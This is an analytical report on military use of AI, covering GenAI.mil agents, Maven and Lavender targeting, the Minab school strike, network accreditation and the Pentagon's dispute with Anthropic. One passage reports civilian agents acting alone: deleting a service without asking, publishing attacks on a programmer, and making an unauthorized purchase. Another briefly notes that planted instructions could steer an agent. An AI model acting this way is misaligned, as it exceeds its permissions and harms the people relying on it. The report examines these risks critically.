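One app screened State Department cables for the command's political adviser. It read hundreds of pages as they came in and summarized the cables that might affect the command, such as those about overflight restrictions or access to bases. This is level 1 on the delegation scale, but it can still do damage, because the adviser may never see a cable that the app wrongly discards, such as one about closed airspace. Someone could read 20 randomly chosen discarded cables each day. That would be 600 a month, enough to find about six mistakes if one discarded cable in a hundred mattered.

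Another tool used 24 hours of data on aircraft and cargo to produce the kind of morning movement summary that logistics sections usually write by hand. When General Randall Reed, the commander, asked what had happened, it listed in about 15 seconds what had moved and how much was late. Samuelson says four or five people used to spend hours on this. If they spent three hours each, the tool saves 12 to 15 staff hours a day.

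The 15 seconds does not include building the tool, keeping its data current or checking the result. The people who used to write the summary might also have telephoned an airfield about an aircraft with no recorded arrival. The command could check whether anything has been lost by having a team write the summary by hand on a few random mornings and comparing it with the tool's version. Like the cable app, this tool is at level 1.

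### GenAI.mil and the agents staff build

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael said the Pentagon had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal on August 31 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

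More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in one week, according to the latest total (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about twenty times the number of Maven users that Harper reported the same week. About half a million people are "power users" of GenAI.mil (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). By these figures, roughly three-quarters of the people who use the portal in a busy week are lighter users.

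Much of the work is ordinary. Michael gives writing a job description as an example of what people discover they can do, and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was trying to catch up with "what's basic in the commercial world". Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have also used the portal to write reports to Congress. These uses are at levels 1 and 2. Some of the work is closer to that of a headquarters. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a GenAI.mil task force is streamlining workflows for the XVIII Airborne Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division.

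Since March 2026, users have also been able to build agents with Agent Designer, which Google announced in *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). A user describes the job in ordinary language and the software builds the agent. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests agents that write after-action reports, turn images into memos or analyze financial data.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) gives usage figures from a Pentagon official. In less than five weeks, users built over 103,000 agents and ran them 1.1 million times. By mid-April, the agents were running about 180,000 times a week, an average of fewer than two runs each. A few popular agents have each run thousands of times. If the 50 most popular agents each ran 2,000 times a week, the others would average less than one run a week.

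The total also implies an average of at least 220,000 runs a week since the launch, more than the current rate of 180,000 that the official gave. The figures are rough, but they suggest that many people built an agent, tried it and lost interest. A large number of agents is therefore weak evidence that the software has taken over much staff work.

Popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Staff estimates are part of planning, and a bad one can mislead everyone who uses it later. But these agents may handle only unclassified material, which excludes classified war plans, and a person is supposed to review each draft. These limits put the agents at level 2 as long as people do the reviews.

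In June 2026 the Department of War (2026) said that more than 1.6 million people had used the portal at least once and that it had cut many tasks "from months to days". A task that took months was probably waiting on someone's desk for most of that time, so the saving in work may be much smaller. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes an official named Glassman, who said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation program, and that this created a crisis just as GenAI.mil became available. Some offices may be using agents to keep up with departed colleagues' work. Output per person would then rise even if the office as a whole did no more than before, or did it less well.

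### Officers disagree about how much has changed

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites a December 2025 DefenseScoop article which reported that users had mixed reactions and many questions when GenAI.mil opened. Nine months later, *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) still described little change at the Pentagon. Action officers, who do the daily staff work there, made charts, wrote papers, gave briefings and coordinated with other offices much as their predecessors did in 1956. Canter, who has been an action officer, is convinced that software could do much of this work.

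Canter's account is compatible with GenAI.mil having 2 million users. He divides the job into receiving a task, assigning it, analyzing it, producing a paper or briefing, and following it through. GenAI.mil mostly speeds up the writing. If a paper takes two days to write and ten to pass through other offices, halving the writing time shortens the whole job by only about 8%. Canter also warns that uneven automation could leave teams that depend on each other working at very different speeds. If one office sends out twice as many papers, they may just wait longer at the next.

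*AI Agents and the Unseen Work of War* (Pessin and Panter, 2026) focuses more on what agents could do for logistics and administration. Bill Pessin, a former Army logistics officer, also discusses the gap between plans, systems and the people who must make them work. His experience is relevant, but he is an executive at Salesforce, which sells AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to expect them to be useful.

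Nichols wants to go furthest, to level 5. He thinks the military should command agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and trust them to continue when they lose contact with their commander. Canter worries that too much automation would weaken officers' critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. Nichols answers that the commander must take responsibility for every risk. That establishes who is to blame for a mistake but gives the commander no more time to notice it.

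Nichols makes a good case for testing agents on the exact job they will do. He cites results in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An agent that writes an excellent staff estimate could still get a simple truck booking wrong.

Nichols's practical evidence comes from his basement, where dozens of agents run on six graphics cards and some Mac minis. They find and buy underpriced computer hardware around the clock, even when he is unreachable. This is a clear account of agents ordering things by themselves, but it describes a hobby, in which a bad purchase costs Nichols some money and does not take supplies that another military unit was counting on.

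Breaking Defense's examples of agents acting alone are civilian too. An Amazon agent reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage. A second agent published essays attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. A third, which ran a newspaper's vending machine, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". The article's military agents analyze data or write drafts, although agents in general can also answer emails and update software.

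The Pentagon's usage figures cannot show whether any of its user-built agents has done such things, because a run counts the same whether the agent drafted a memo that nobody read or emailed a supplier. The department could tell how many of its agents had moved beyond level 2 if it also counted the messages, files and orders they sent, and how many of those a person had opened first.

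## Use in the wars in Gaza and Iran

Military headquarters have used targeting software in the wars in Gaza since 2023 and in Iran since February 2026. Reporters have reconstructed some of what officers checked before approving strikes, but most of their sources spoke anonymously, so the details are less certain than the general picture.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military used a program called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets in Gaza and another called Lavender to propose people. Tech Brew reports that a former Israeli chief of staff said one system, probably the Gospel, could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year under the older method.

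According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the +972 report, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many suspicious characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point. Both programs were at level 3 of the delegation scale, and nothing in these reports suggests that either was an agent.

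Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, according to a +972 passage reprinted by Longreads (2024). It did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (Common Dreams). At first, B. and colleagues checked that the software had not made a mistake. Later they checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from the voice.

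The 20 seconds is therefore one officer's estimate for one step, and an examination of the likely harm to bystanders still followed. What the officers checked matters more than how long they took, because ten minutes of the same check would have missed the same mistakes. The sources said that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, and that some of the people misidentified had only a loose connection to a militant group. Lavender relied on phones to find its suspects. Listening to a voice can reveal that a militant's wife now has his phone, but not that his brother has it or that its owner was never a militant.

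+972 reported that intelligence staff got the 10% error rate by checking a sample of several hundred names by hand. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. According to Fortune, the data behind Lavender included some civil defense workers. If the people who checked the sample also counted such workers as militants, the true error rate was higher than 10%.

A ten-minute check of the file for each of the 37,000 names seems to have been feasible, although it would have delayed some strikes and the targets could have moved in the meantime. It would have taken nearly 6,200 hours, or 26 working days for 30 officers, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name. An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. That may be true of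 a full investigation of each person, which could take days.

Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military told The Guardian that the system was merely a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military did not use AI to identify militants. It also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Officers may have hardly checked targets despite this rule, so the statement does not refute B.'s account of what happened on a shift. Records of how long each approval took could refute it, but the military has not published any.

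Later reporting supported the account of haste more than the specific figures. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that the military had used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days and then adopted an unproven AI-based system to find new ones on a vast scale. The 20-second and 10% figures still come mainly from +972's unnamed sources, whom Fortune could not verify. Automation bias may help explain why B. stopped checking, but commanders had already decided to drop the requirement for thorough checks.

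### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The American part of the campaign was called Operation Epic Fury. CSIS writes that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before they had it. CSIS does not attribute the figure to a named official. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a related data platform had enabled forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" over the whole campaign. Harper reports that Stanley told a conference in September that this had taken 38 days. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) gives a figure between CSIS's and Stanley's.

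| Period | Targets struck | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | One every 86 seconds | CSIS |
| First 12 days, to March 11 | 5,500 | About 458 a day | Washington Post |
| 38 days | 13,000 | About 342 a day | Stanley |

If the three counts define a target the same way, the pace fell after the first day to an average of about 410 targets a day until March 11, and about 290 a day after that. The decline is consistent with the opening strikes using up a list that analysts had prepared in advance, so the first day is a poor measure of how fast software finds targets. The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many ships, aircraft and missiles are in range, so Maven cannot have produced the tenfold increase alone.

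It is tempting to conclude that each target got 86 seconds of review (86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000). But the average describes how often targets were hit, and most of the checking could have taken place much earlier. The United States had been drawing up targets for a possible war with Iran for decades, a former senior defense official told the Post. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Several teams can also work at once. If ten cells had spent two weeks of eight-hour days rechecking 1,000 targets, each target would have had 67 minutes of one cell's time:

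(10 cells × 14 days × 8 hours) ÷ 1,000 targets = 1.12 hours

These inputs are invented, because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many cells there were or how long they worked. The real figure could also be below 86 seconds for some targets. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, and officers may have approved some of the older ones in batches without opening the files. The number of targets doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed them.

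The official claims about targeting speed differ. Stanley testified that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", but a page later put the fall in the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East at weeks to hours. Both may be right if the seconds refer to one step, such as pulling up a target's data, and the hours to the complete process. The hours are more useful for judging how fast a headquarters decides.

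### Who approved targets, and what Claude did

Targets for American strikes go through several stages of human review, whether or not AI proposes them. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an office responsible for keeping its file up to date. Officers nominate targets from the database, lawyers review them, and a commander approves them, usually a three-star general or admiral but sometimes someone more senior. People check the list again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

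This is the normal procedure, but three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been checked again, given the speed and scale of the campaign. A three-star commander who spent one minute on each of 1,000 targets would need almost 17 hours, so that officer presumably relied on subordinates, approved targets in groups, or signed many of them well before the war. No public account establishes which.

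Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said on March 11 that humans always make the final decisions, but DefenseScoop points out that he did not name the AI systems involved. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports that he told a Pentagon briefing in April that "Humans are always in the loop". There is no public evidence that he was wrong. But B. also made the final decision, so Cooper's assurance is as consistent with a 20-second check as with a careful one. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses raised a similar concern with Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI leaves less time to intervene. If NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* is right that those leaders had learned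 little about AI's role in Iran, Congress was poorly placed to judge.

According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance while planners were preparing the attack. This puts it at level 3. The role of Claude, which Maven still ran on at the time, is less clear. Two people familiar with the pairing told the Post that it had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Albergotti's sources described a smaller role, in which Claude quickly scanned and summarized relevant documents, which is level 1. Only his sources identify a specific task for Claude, but both accounts can be true, because planners spend much of their week reading documents.

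CSIS cites an unnamed official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, those gains would make it fifty times faster, but the official apparently did not explain which steps this covers. Even if a headquarters assembled its target lists that quickly, it would still have to wait for lawyers and commanders. No public source shows Claude choosing a target in Iran or carrying out steps of a strike by itself as an agent. Stanley's testimony mentions an "Agentic Warfighting" project with European Command as a next step.

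The military had reportedly used Claude in combat before, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) also dates the operation to January, but CSIS dates it to February, which is when the press reported Claude's part in it. According to CSIS, Claude ran through an unspecified Palantir system. Nobody has disclosed what Claude was used for, which could be anything from summarizing reports on guard shifts to proposing the hour of the assault. The operation therefore shows only that commanders were willing to have a language model available during a raid.

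### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is uncertain. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and Iranian state media later counted 168 children and 14 adults. Four months after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) wrote that there was still no final accounting of what had happened.

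A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that officers at Central Command had created the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of the naval base next door. One person told the Post that the target list described it as a factory.

The building's status had been changing for a decade, and there were several chances to notice. The table combines the Post's study of satellite images, CNN's account (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*), and a July letter from 25 senators that relies on press reports (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

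| When | What there was to notice | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | New walls, separate entrances and a play area in satellite images | The targeting database still treated the building as military |
| 2019 | An analyst wrote that the site seemed to have become a school | The remark went into a tool with no connection to the targeting database |
| After 2019 | Reviewers looked at the site several more times | Nobody updated the database |
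| Shortly before the war | Warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date | Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" |
| Last 24 to 48 hours | The usual final review | Unclear whether anyone compared old images with new ones |

The use of old data is the best-supported finding, because accounts from several news organizations and the preliminary investigation agree on it. The bypassed warnings are almost as important but rest on CNN's unnamed sources. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarizes CNN's report, says the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets and repeatedly flagged old intelligence for re-verification. If so, the software worked as designed, and people with the authority to stop and check decided not to. It would help to know how many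 targets carried such a warning, because people soon stop noticing alerts if they appear on half of all targets.

These reports do not support the claim that an AI model chose the school. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target lists and missed the changes in the images. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that AI's part was still unclear in May and that officials considered human error more likely. A former senior defense official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. Maven was ranking targets and issuing coordinates before the attack, but no published finding establishes whether it handled this one. If it did, it may have passed on an old mistake, adding a precise coordinate and a rank.

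Software without AI seems to have contributed. The 2019 remark could not reach the people who needed it because two systems were not connected, a kind of failure that platforms like Maven are supposed to prevent. Human organization also contributed. Someone familiar with military targeting told the Post that keeping this file current was probably the job of either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency. If each office can assume the other is responsible, neither may do it. In a letter released by his office, Senator Tim Kaine asked what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target once an analyst has raised a concern.

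As far as is publicly known, the military has been slow to find out more. Central Command received the investigator's report in April but did not release it. Analysts normally also carry out a third stage of damage assessment, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but CNN's sources said nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official replied that the formal investigation replaced that stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years and involving many layers. The sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews. While the strikes continued, this would have prevented staffs who were still approving targets from the same database from learning which entries to distrust.

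In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have published them since.

### More targets or better data

When software supplies more targets, reviewers have less attention for each one, a concern Just Security raises about the first day in Iran. The accounts of Minab partly support it. CNN's sources described a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and the Post's sources thought the staff updating the files may have been overwhelmed. But the senators note that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so much of the hurry came from a choice about when to start and how much to hit on the first day. Software made that choice easier, but it did not force anyone to skip a check.

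Mistaken strikes also happened before this software. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan in which the military misidentified and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. ProPublica reports that in 2025 Trump officials sidelined a plan the Pentagon had been preparing to reduce civilian deaths. A headquarters that has lost the people whose job is to question targets will make more mistakes, whether it works quickly or slowly.

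Supporters of the software argue that better data would prevent many targeting errors. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because it had too few analysts. The argument is strong for Minab, where a routine internet search might have revealed the school. According to Albergotti, the school appeared in Iranian business listings, and he thinks AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. That is plausible for a fixed building with years of images, though nobody has tested it. Finding new or moving targets is harder. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. The models have probably improved since.

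The two arguments partly concern different measures, because one is about the number of mistakes and the other is about the share of targets that are mistakes. Suppose a staff strikes 100 targets and 2% are wrong, which means two strikes hit the wrong place. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, ten strikes hit the wrong place, five times as many. A supporter could answer that a faster campaign saves lives elsewhere by leaving the enemy less able to strike back, and the Post's sources said the pace did reduce Iran's ability to counterattack. No public evidence shows how those two effects balanced in Iran.

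Connecting the 2019 remark to the targeting database might have saved the school, but only if commanders had acted on it. They reportedly went ahead despite a warning that their intelligence was old, and they could have done the same after a second warning. A safer design would block approval of any target with an expired file until an officer had checked a new image.

Comparing old and new images of targets need not slow a campaign much. Suppose a program had done this for the first 1,000 targets and raised a false alarm on 5% of them. Analysts who spent an hour on each false alarm would have needed 50 hours to clear them, or about one working day for six people, and the United States had weeks to prepare.

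## Network approval, classification and scattered data

The 2019 remark about the Minab school was stored in a tool with no link to the targeting database, and such gaps are common in American headquarters. Data reaches an operations center through many systems on many screens, and analysts retype it into another. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls this the "swivel chair" approach. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting data and 3% analyzing it. He was surely speaking loosely, but if he was even roughly right, software that only fetched data would have helped those analysts more than software that reasoned about it.

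### A plan with missing owners

The Pentagon has been trying since 2019 to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders. GAO reviewed the effort for more than two years and met officials from all eleven combatant commands. It found that the department had requested over $1.4 billion for the effort in fiscal 2025 but had no framework for guiding the spending or measuring progress. The armed services were building their own systems largely in isolation.

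Officials told GAO that overly strict classification was a significant hindrance, but they knew of nobody working on it. The team in charge of the effort said such problems were outside its responsibilities. No office is therefore responsible for solving the problem when a staff officer can't get a file released.

Headquarters work improved where systems were connected. Planners at Central Command used to collect operational information from one group and supply information from another, then combine the two in slides. After the Chief Digital and AI Office linked two large data systems, planners could immediately see whether a course of action would run into supply problems. Central Command also told GAO that data-sharing and processing tools from one experiment had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. That was at least ten months before the war with Iran. CSIS's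 tenfold figure for the war's first day may have the same origin. If so, part of the improvement credited to AI came from better-connected systems.

GAO still lists all three of its recommendations as open. It changes that status only after confirming what an agency has done, so the department may have made progress that the list does not show. A later audit, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), covers one part of the same plan and is public only in redacted form.

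### Two pilots and a missing record

One missing record can hold up a plan, as an F-35 example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco shows. Two aircraft and two pilots are free, but the scheduling software can't determine whether the pilots are qualified on the missile, because the squadron treats their qualifications as local administrative data.

An agent in this position can assume that the pilots are qualified and risk planning a mission nobody can fly, assume that they aren't and waste two aircraft, or ask the squadron. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list other last-minute questions of this kind from their own experience, such as which types of Tomahawk are in a ship's working missile cells if half the cells have failed.

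Connecting the records would not make them correct. The F-35 mission depends on at least eight of them, one for each of its four missiles, two aircraft and two pilots. If each record is right 98% of the time, all eight are right only 85% of the time:

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

Of 100 such missions in a day, about 15 would depend on at least one wrong record. Phoning the squadron is slow, but the person who answers may know that a pilot's qualification lapsed yesterday.

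The owners of such data often resist sharing it. They worry that outsiders will misread it, find errors in it or ignore its limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these concerns reasonable but want the owners to help build the connections instead of refusing access. That seems right, since the owners understand the entries better than programmers do.

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to enforce the "DoD Data Decrees", which require every military department and component to keep a catalog of its data, the interfaces to its systems and the ways to get access, at all classification levels. With a good catalog, an agent could find out that the squadron's qualification file exists. Someone would still have to keep the file current and put it in a form that software can read.

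There is reason for doubt, because the Pentagon's main policy review had already called for common data standards, from intelligence to personnel systems, twenty years earlier. Since then the military has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see relatively little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, trucks, drivers, spare parts and pilots. The new order does at least give one office the job of enforcing it.

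### What an agent sees on one network

The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage its release could do. The Pentagon keeps separate networks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. A headquarters moves files between them through a guard, a system that checks each file's format, labels and content against a set of rules and blocks any file that fails. Moving information to a less protected network is riskier, so the checks are stricter and may include review by a person.

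In the earlier example of the storm-damaged port, the truck bookings and the harbor master's emails might be on the unclassified network, the corps' plan on the secret one, and a report of saboteurs near the second port on the top secret one. An agent with access only to the unclassified network could recommend the second port with complete confidence because it would not have the report of saboteurs. An agent on the secret network could work from copies of the truck bookings, but its new orders to the drivers would have to pass through a guard to reach the unclassified network. If the guard blocked those orders, an agent set up to execute after approval (level 4) could only recommend (level 3).

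Other labels restrict who may read a file, such as NOFORN, which bars all foreigners. GAO mentions a secret database with this label that is critical to cooperation among Australia, Britain and the United States. Such labels can be hard to change once applied, even if everyone involved agrees that sharing would serve American interests. The military departments can classify data but lack the authority to arrange its transfer between classification levels, and officials told GAO that this contributes to some of the largest delays.

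Agents could make the problem worse. A summary normally has to carry the strictest label of any source it draws on. If 5% of reports are NOFORN and an agent reads 40 reports chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is NOFORN is 87%:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Allies would then be unable to read most of the agent's summaries, even though they could read 38 of the 40 reports behind a typical one. The agent could write a second version using only the reports open to allies, if the labels were accurate and it tracked which report each fact came from.

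Keeping networks separate also protects the data on them. If an enemy plants an instruction in a report and the agent obeys it, the agent can't send war plans to a network it can't reach. A staff that connected all its networks would lose that protection and have to rely on the agent's permissions.

### Permission to run

Software needs a formal security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it may run on a military network. The method for granting it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes security standards for federal agencies. The table shows how the method applies to the port agent.

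| Step | Who does what | For the port agent | What could undo it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category | The owner rates the harm from a leak, a false entry or an outage | A false channel depth is worse than an hour's outage | The agent gains access to convoy routes |
| Controls | The owner chooses safeguards from a standard catalog of more than a thousand and installs them | Logins, logs, limits on which records it can open | A new tool reaches records outside those limits |
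| Assessment | An assessor tests the safeguards and lists the flaws | Tries to make it open files closed to its user | A new model responds differently to the same trick |
| Decision | The authorizing official, who answers for the remaining risk, approves, sets conditions or refuses | Lets it read port records but not change them | An officer wants it to book trucks |
| Monitoring | The owner reports changes and fixes flaws | Tracks updates to its software | Its memory changes daily without an update |

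The approval process assumes that software will stay much the same after it is assessed, and an authorization has traditionally lasted up to three years. But an agent's behavior can change within days, even if its code does not. For example, an agent could store a note that a port reports late and keep relying on it for months after the port has improved. A process that looks for new software versions would miss this kind of change.

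Approving every agent separately is hardly possible. Pentagon staff built 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and at one hour per agent, one assessor would need more than 50 years to approve them all. The practical alternative is to approve the platform along with firm limits on what any agent built there may open, change or send. An assessor would then test whether those limits hold regardless of what an agent has learned.

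The Pentagon began two reforms in 2025. Its Software Fast Track asks vendors to list the components of their software and supply outside assessments, and uses AI to help review them. A new risk-management method, announced that September, relies more on automated, continuous monitoring. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy listed authorizations to operate among the obstacles to remove, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Continuous monitoring suits agents better than a review every three years, provided that it covers their actions, because an agent with secure code could still send a convoy schedule to the wrong ally.

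In an internal memo from September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer rated an early version of Next Generation Command and Control a very high risk. Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building the system for Army divisions. Users could open data regardless of their clearance, the system did not log what they did, and one application had 25 serious flaws in its code. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems, and Anduril called the memo outdated. Divisions are tactical units, but a theater headquarters would also have trouble investigating a mistake if its software kept no log.

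### Old networks and scarce computers

Pentagon networks are in poor condition. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is responsible for running and defending them, said in September 2026 that the military had put off their maintenance for three decades, to its "potential peril". *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports that AI now lets attackers combine seemingly minor flaws into a serious attack. Stanton said the number of previously unknown flaws has grown tenfold.

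Stanton wants more automation in network defense but refuses to let anyone run an agent on his networks without understanding what it does. His example is an agent that changes a setting and cuts off an infantryman's radio during a firefight. He suggested testing such changes first on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. He was talking about agents that manage networks, but a logistics agent with permission to reroute trucks deserves the same caution, because the people who depend on its changes are also far from the screen.

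Agents also need computers secure enough for classified work. James Mazol, the research official who gave Maven's user numbers, calls the shortage of them one of the department's biggest challenges. Harper reports that Mazol said the department can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. Mazol wants Congress to pay for "AI Arsenal", a program of government-owned data centers run by contractors, with smaller computers in important theaters and near the front.

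The shortage probably limits how many agents a headquarters can run, but it does not rule them out, because a model trained elsewhere can still run on a classified network. A chatbot answers a question with one or two calls to a model, while the port request went through eight steps, some of which would need many calls each.

### The contract dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude had passed security reviews before the Pentagon decided to remove it. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude received the highest cloud security authorizations for unclassified work. The fullest account of the early dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

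Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the department used the model.

In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

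For a headquarters, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare would most plausibly prohibit strikes at level 5 and not affect levels 1 to 4. Given the department's later assurance about Agent Network, the disputed term apparently prohibited something its main agent program is not supposed to do anyway. The disagreement was largely about who sets the limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the government's case well, arguing that commanders can't be certain what they may do with critical software if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic replied that it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it would help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

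On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The next day the United States went to war with Iran while Claude was still running in Maven. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

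Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On August 27 the California court ruled largely in Anthropic's favor. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, and its lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The only remaining rationale was distrust of the company, and the court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The court added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

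The appeals court in Washington, which considered the second law, decided the other way. In April it refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable such models are, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box". On September 25 those two judges upheld the designation over the third's dissent, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk.

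Unpredictability alone is a weak reason to exclude one company, because every supplier's language models are unpredictable. The government's better argument adds distrust of the company, since a buyer who cannot inspect a model has to rely on its maker's good faith. But if a public disagreement is enough to show bad faith, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about their models' weaknesses, which staffs need to know about.

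On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the September ruling leaves the designation under the second law in force.

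### Replacing the model

Before another model can replace Claude on a classified network, someone has to bring it in, install it on secure computers and connect it to protected systems, even though Palantir describes its software as able to work with many models. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told an interviewer that this takes a lot of work and that he could not simply turn on a few other models. He said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be again.

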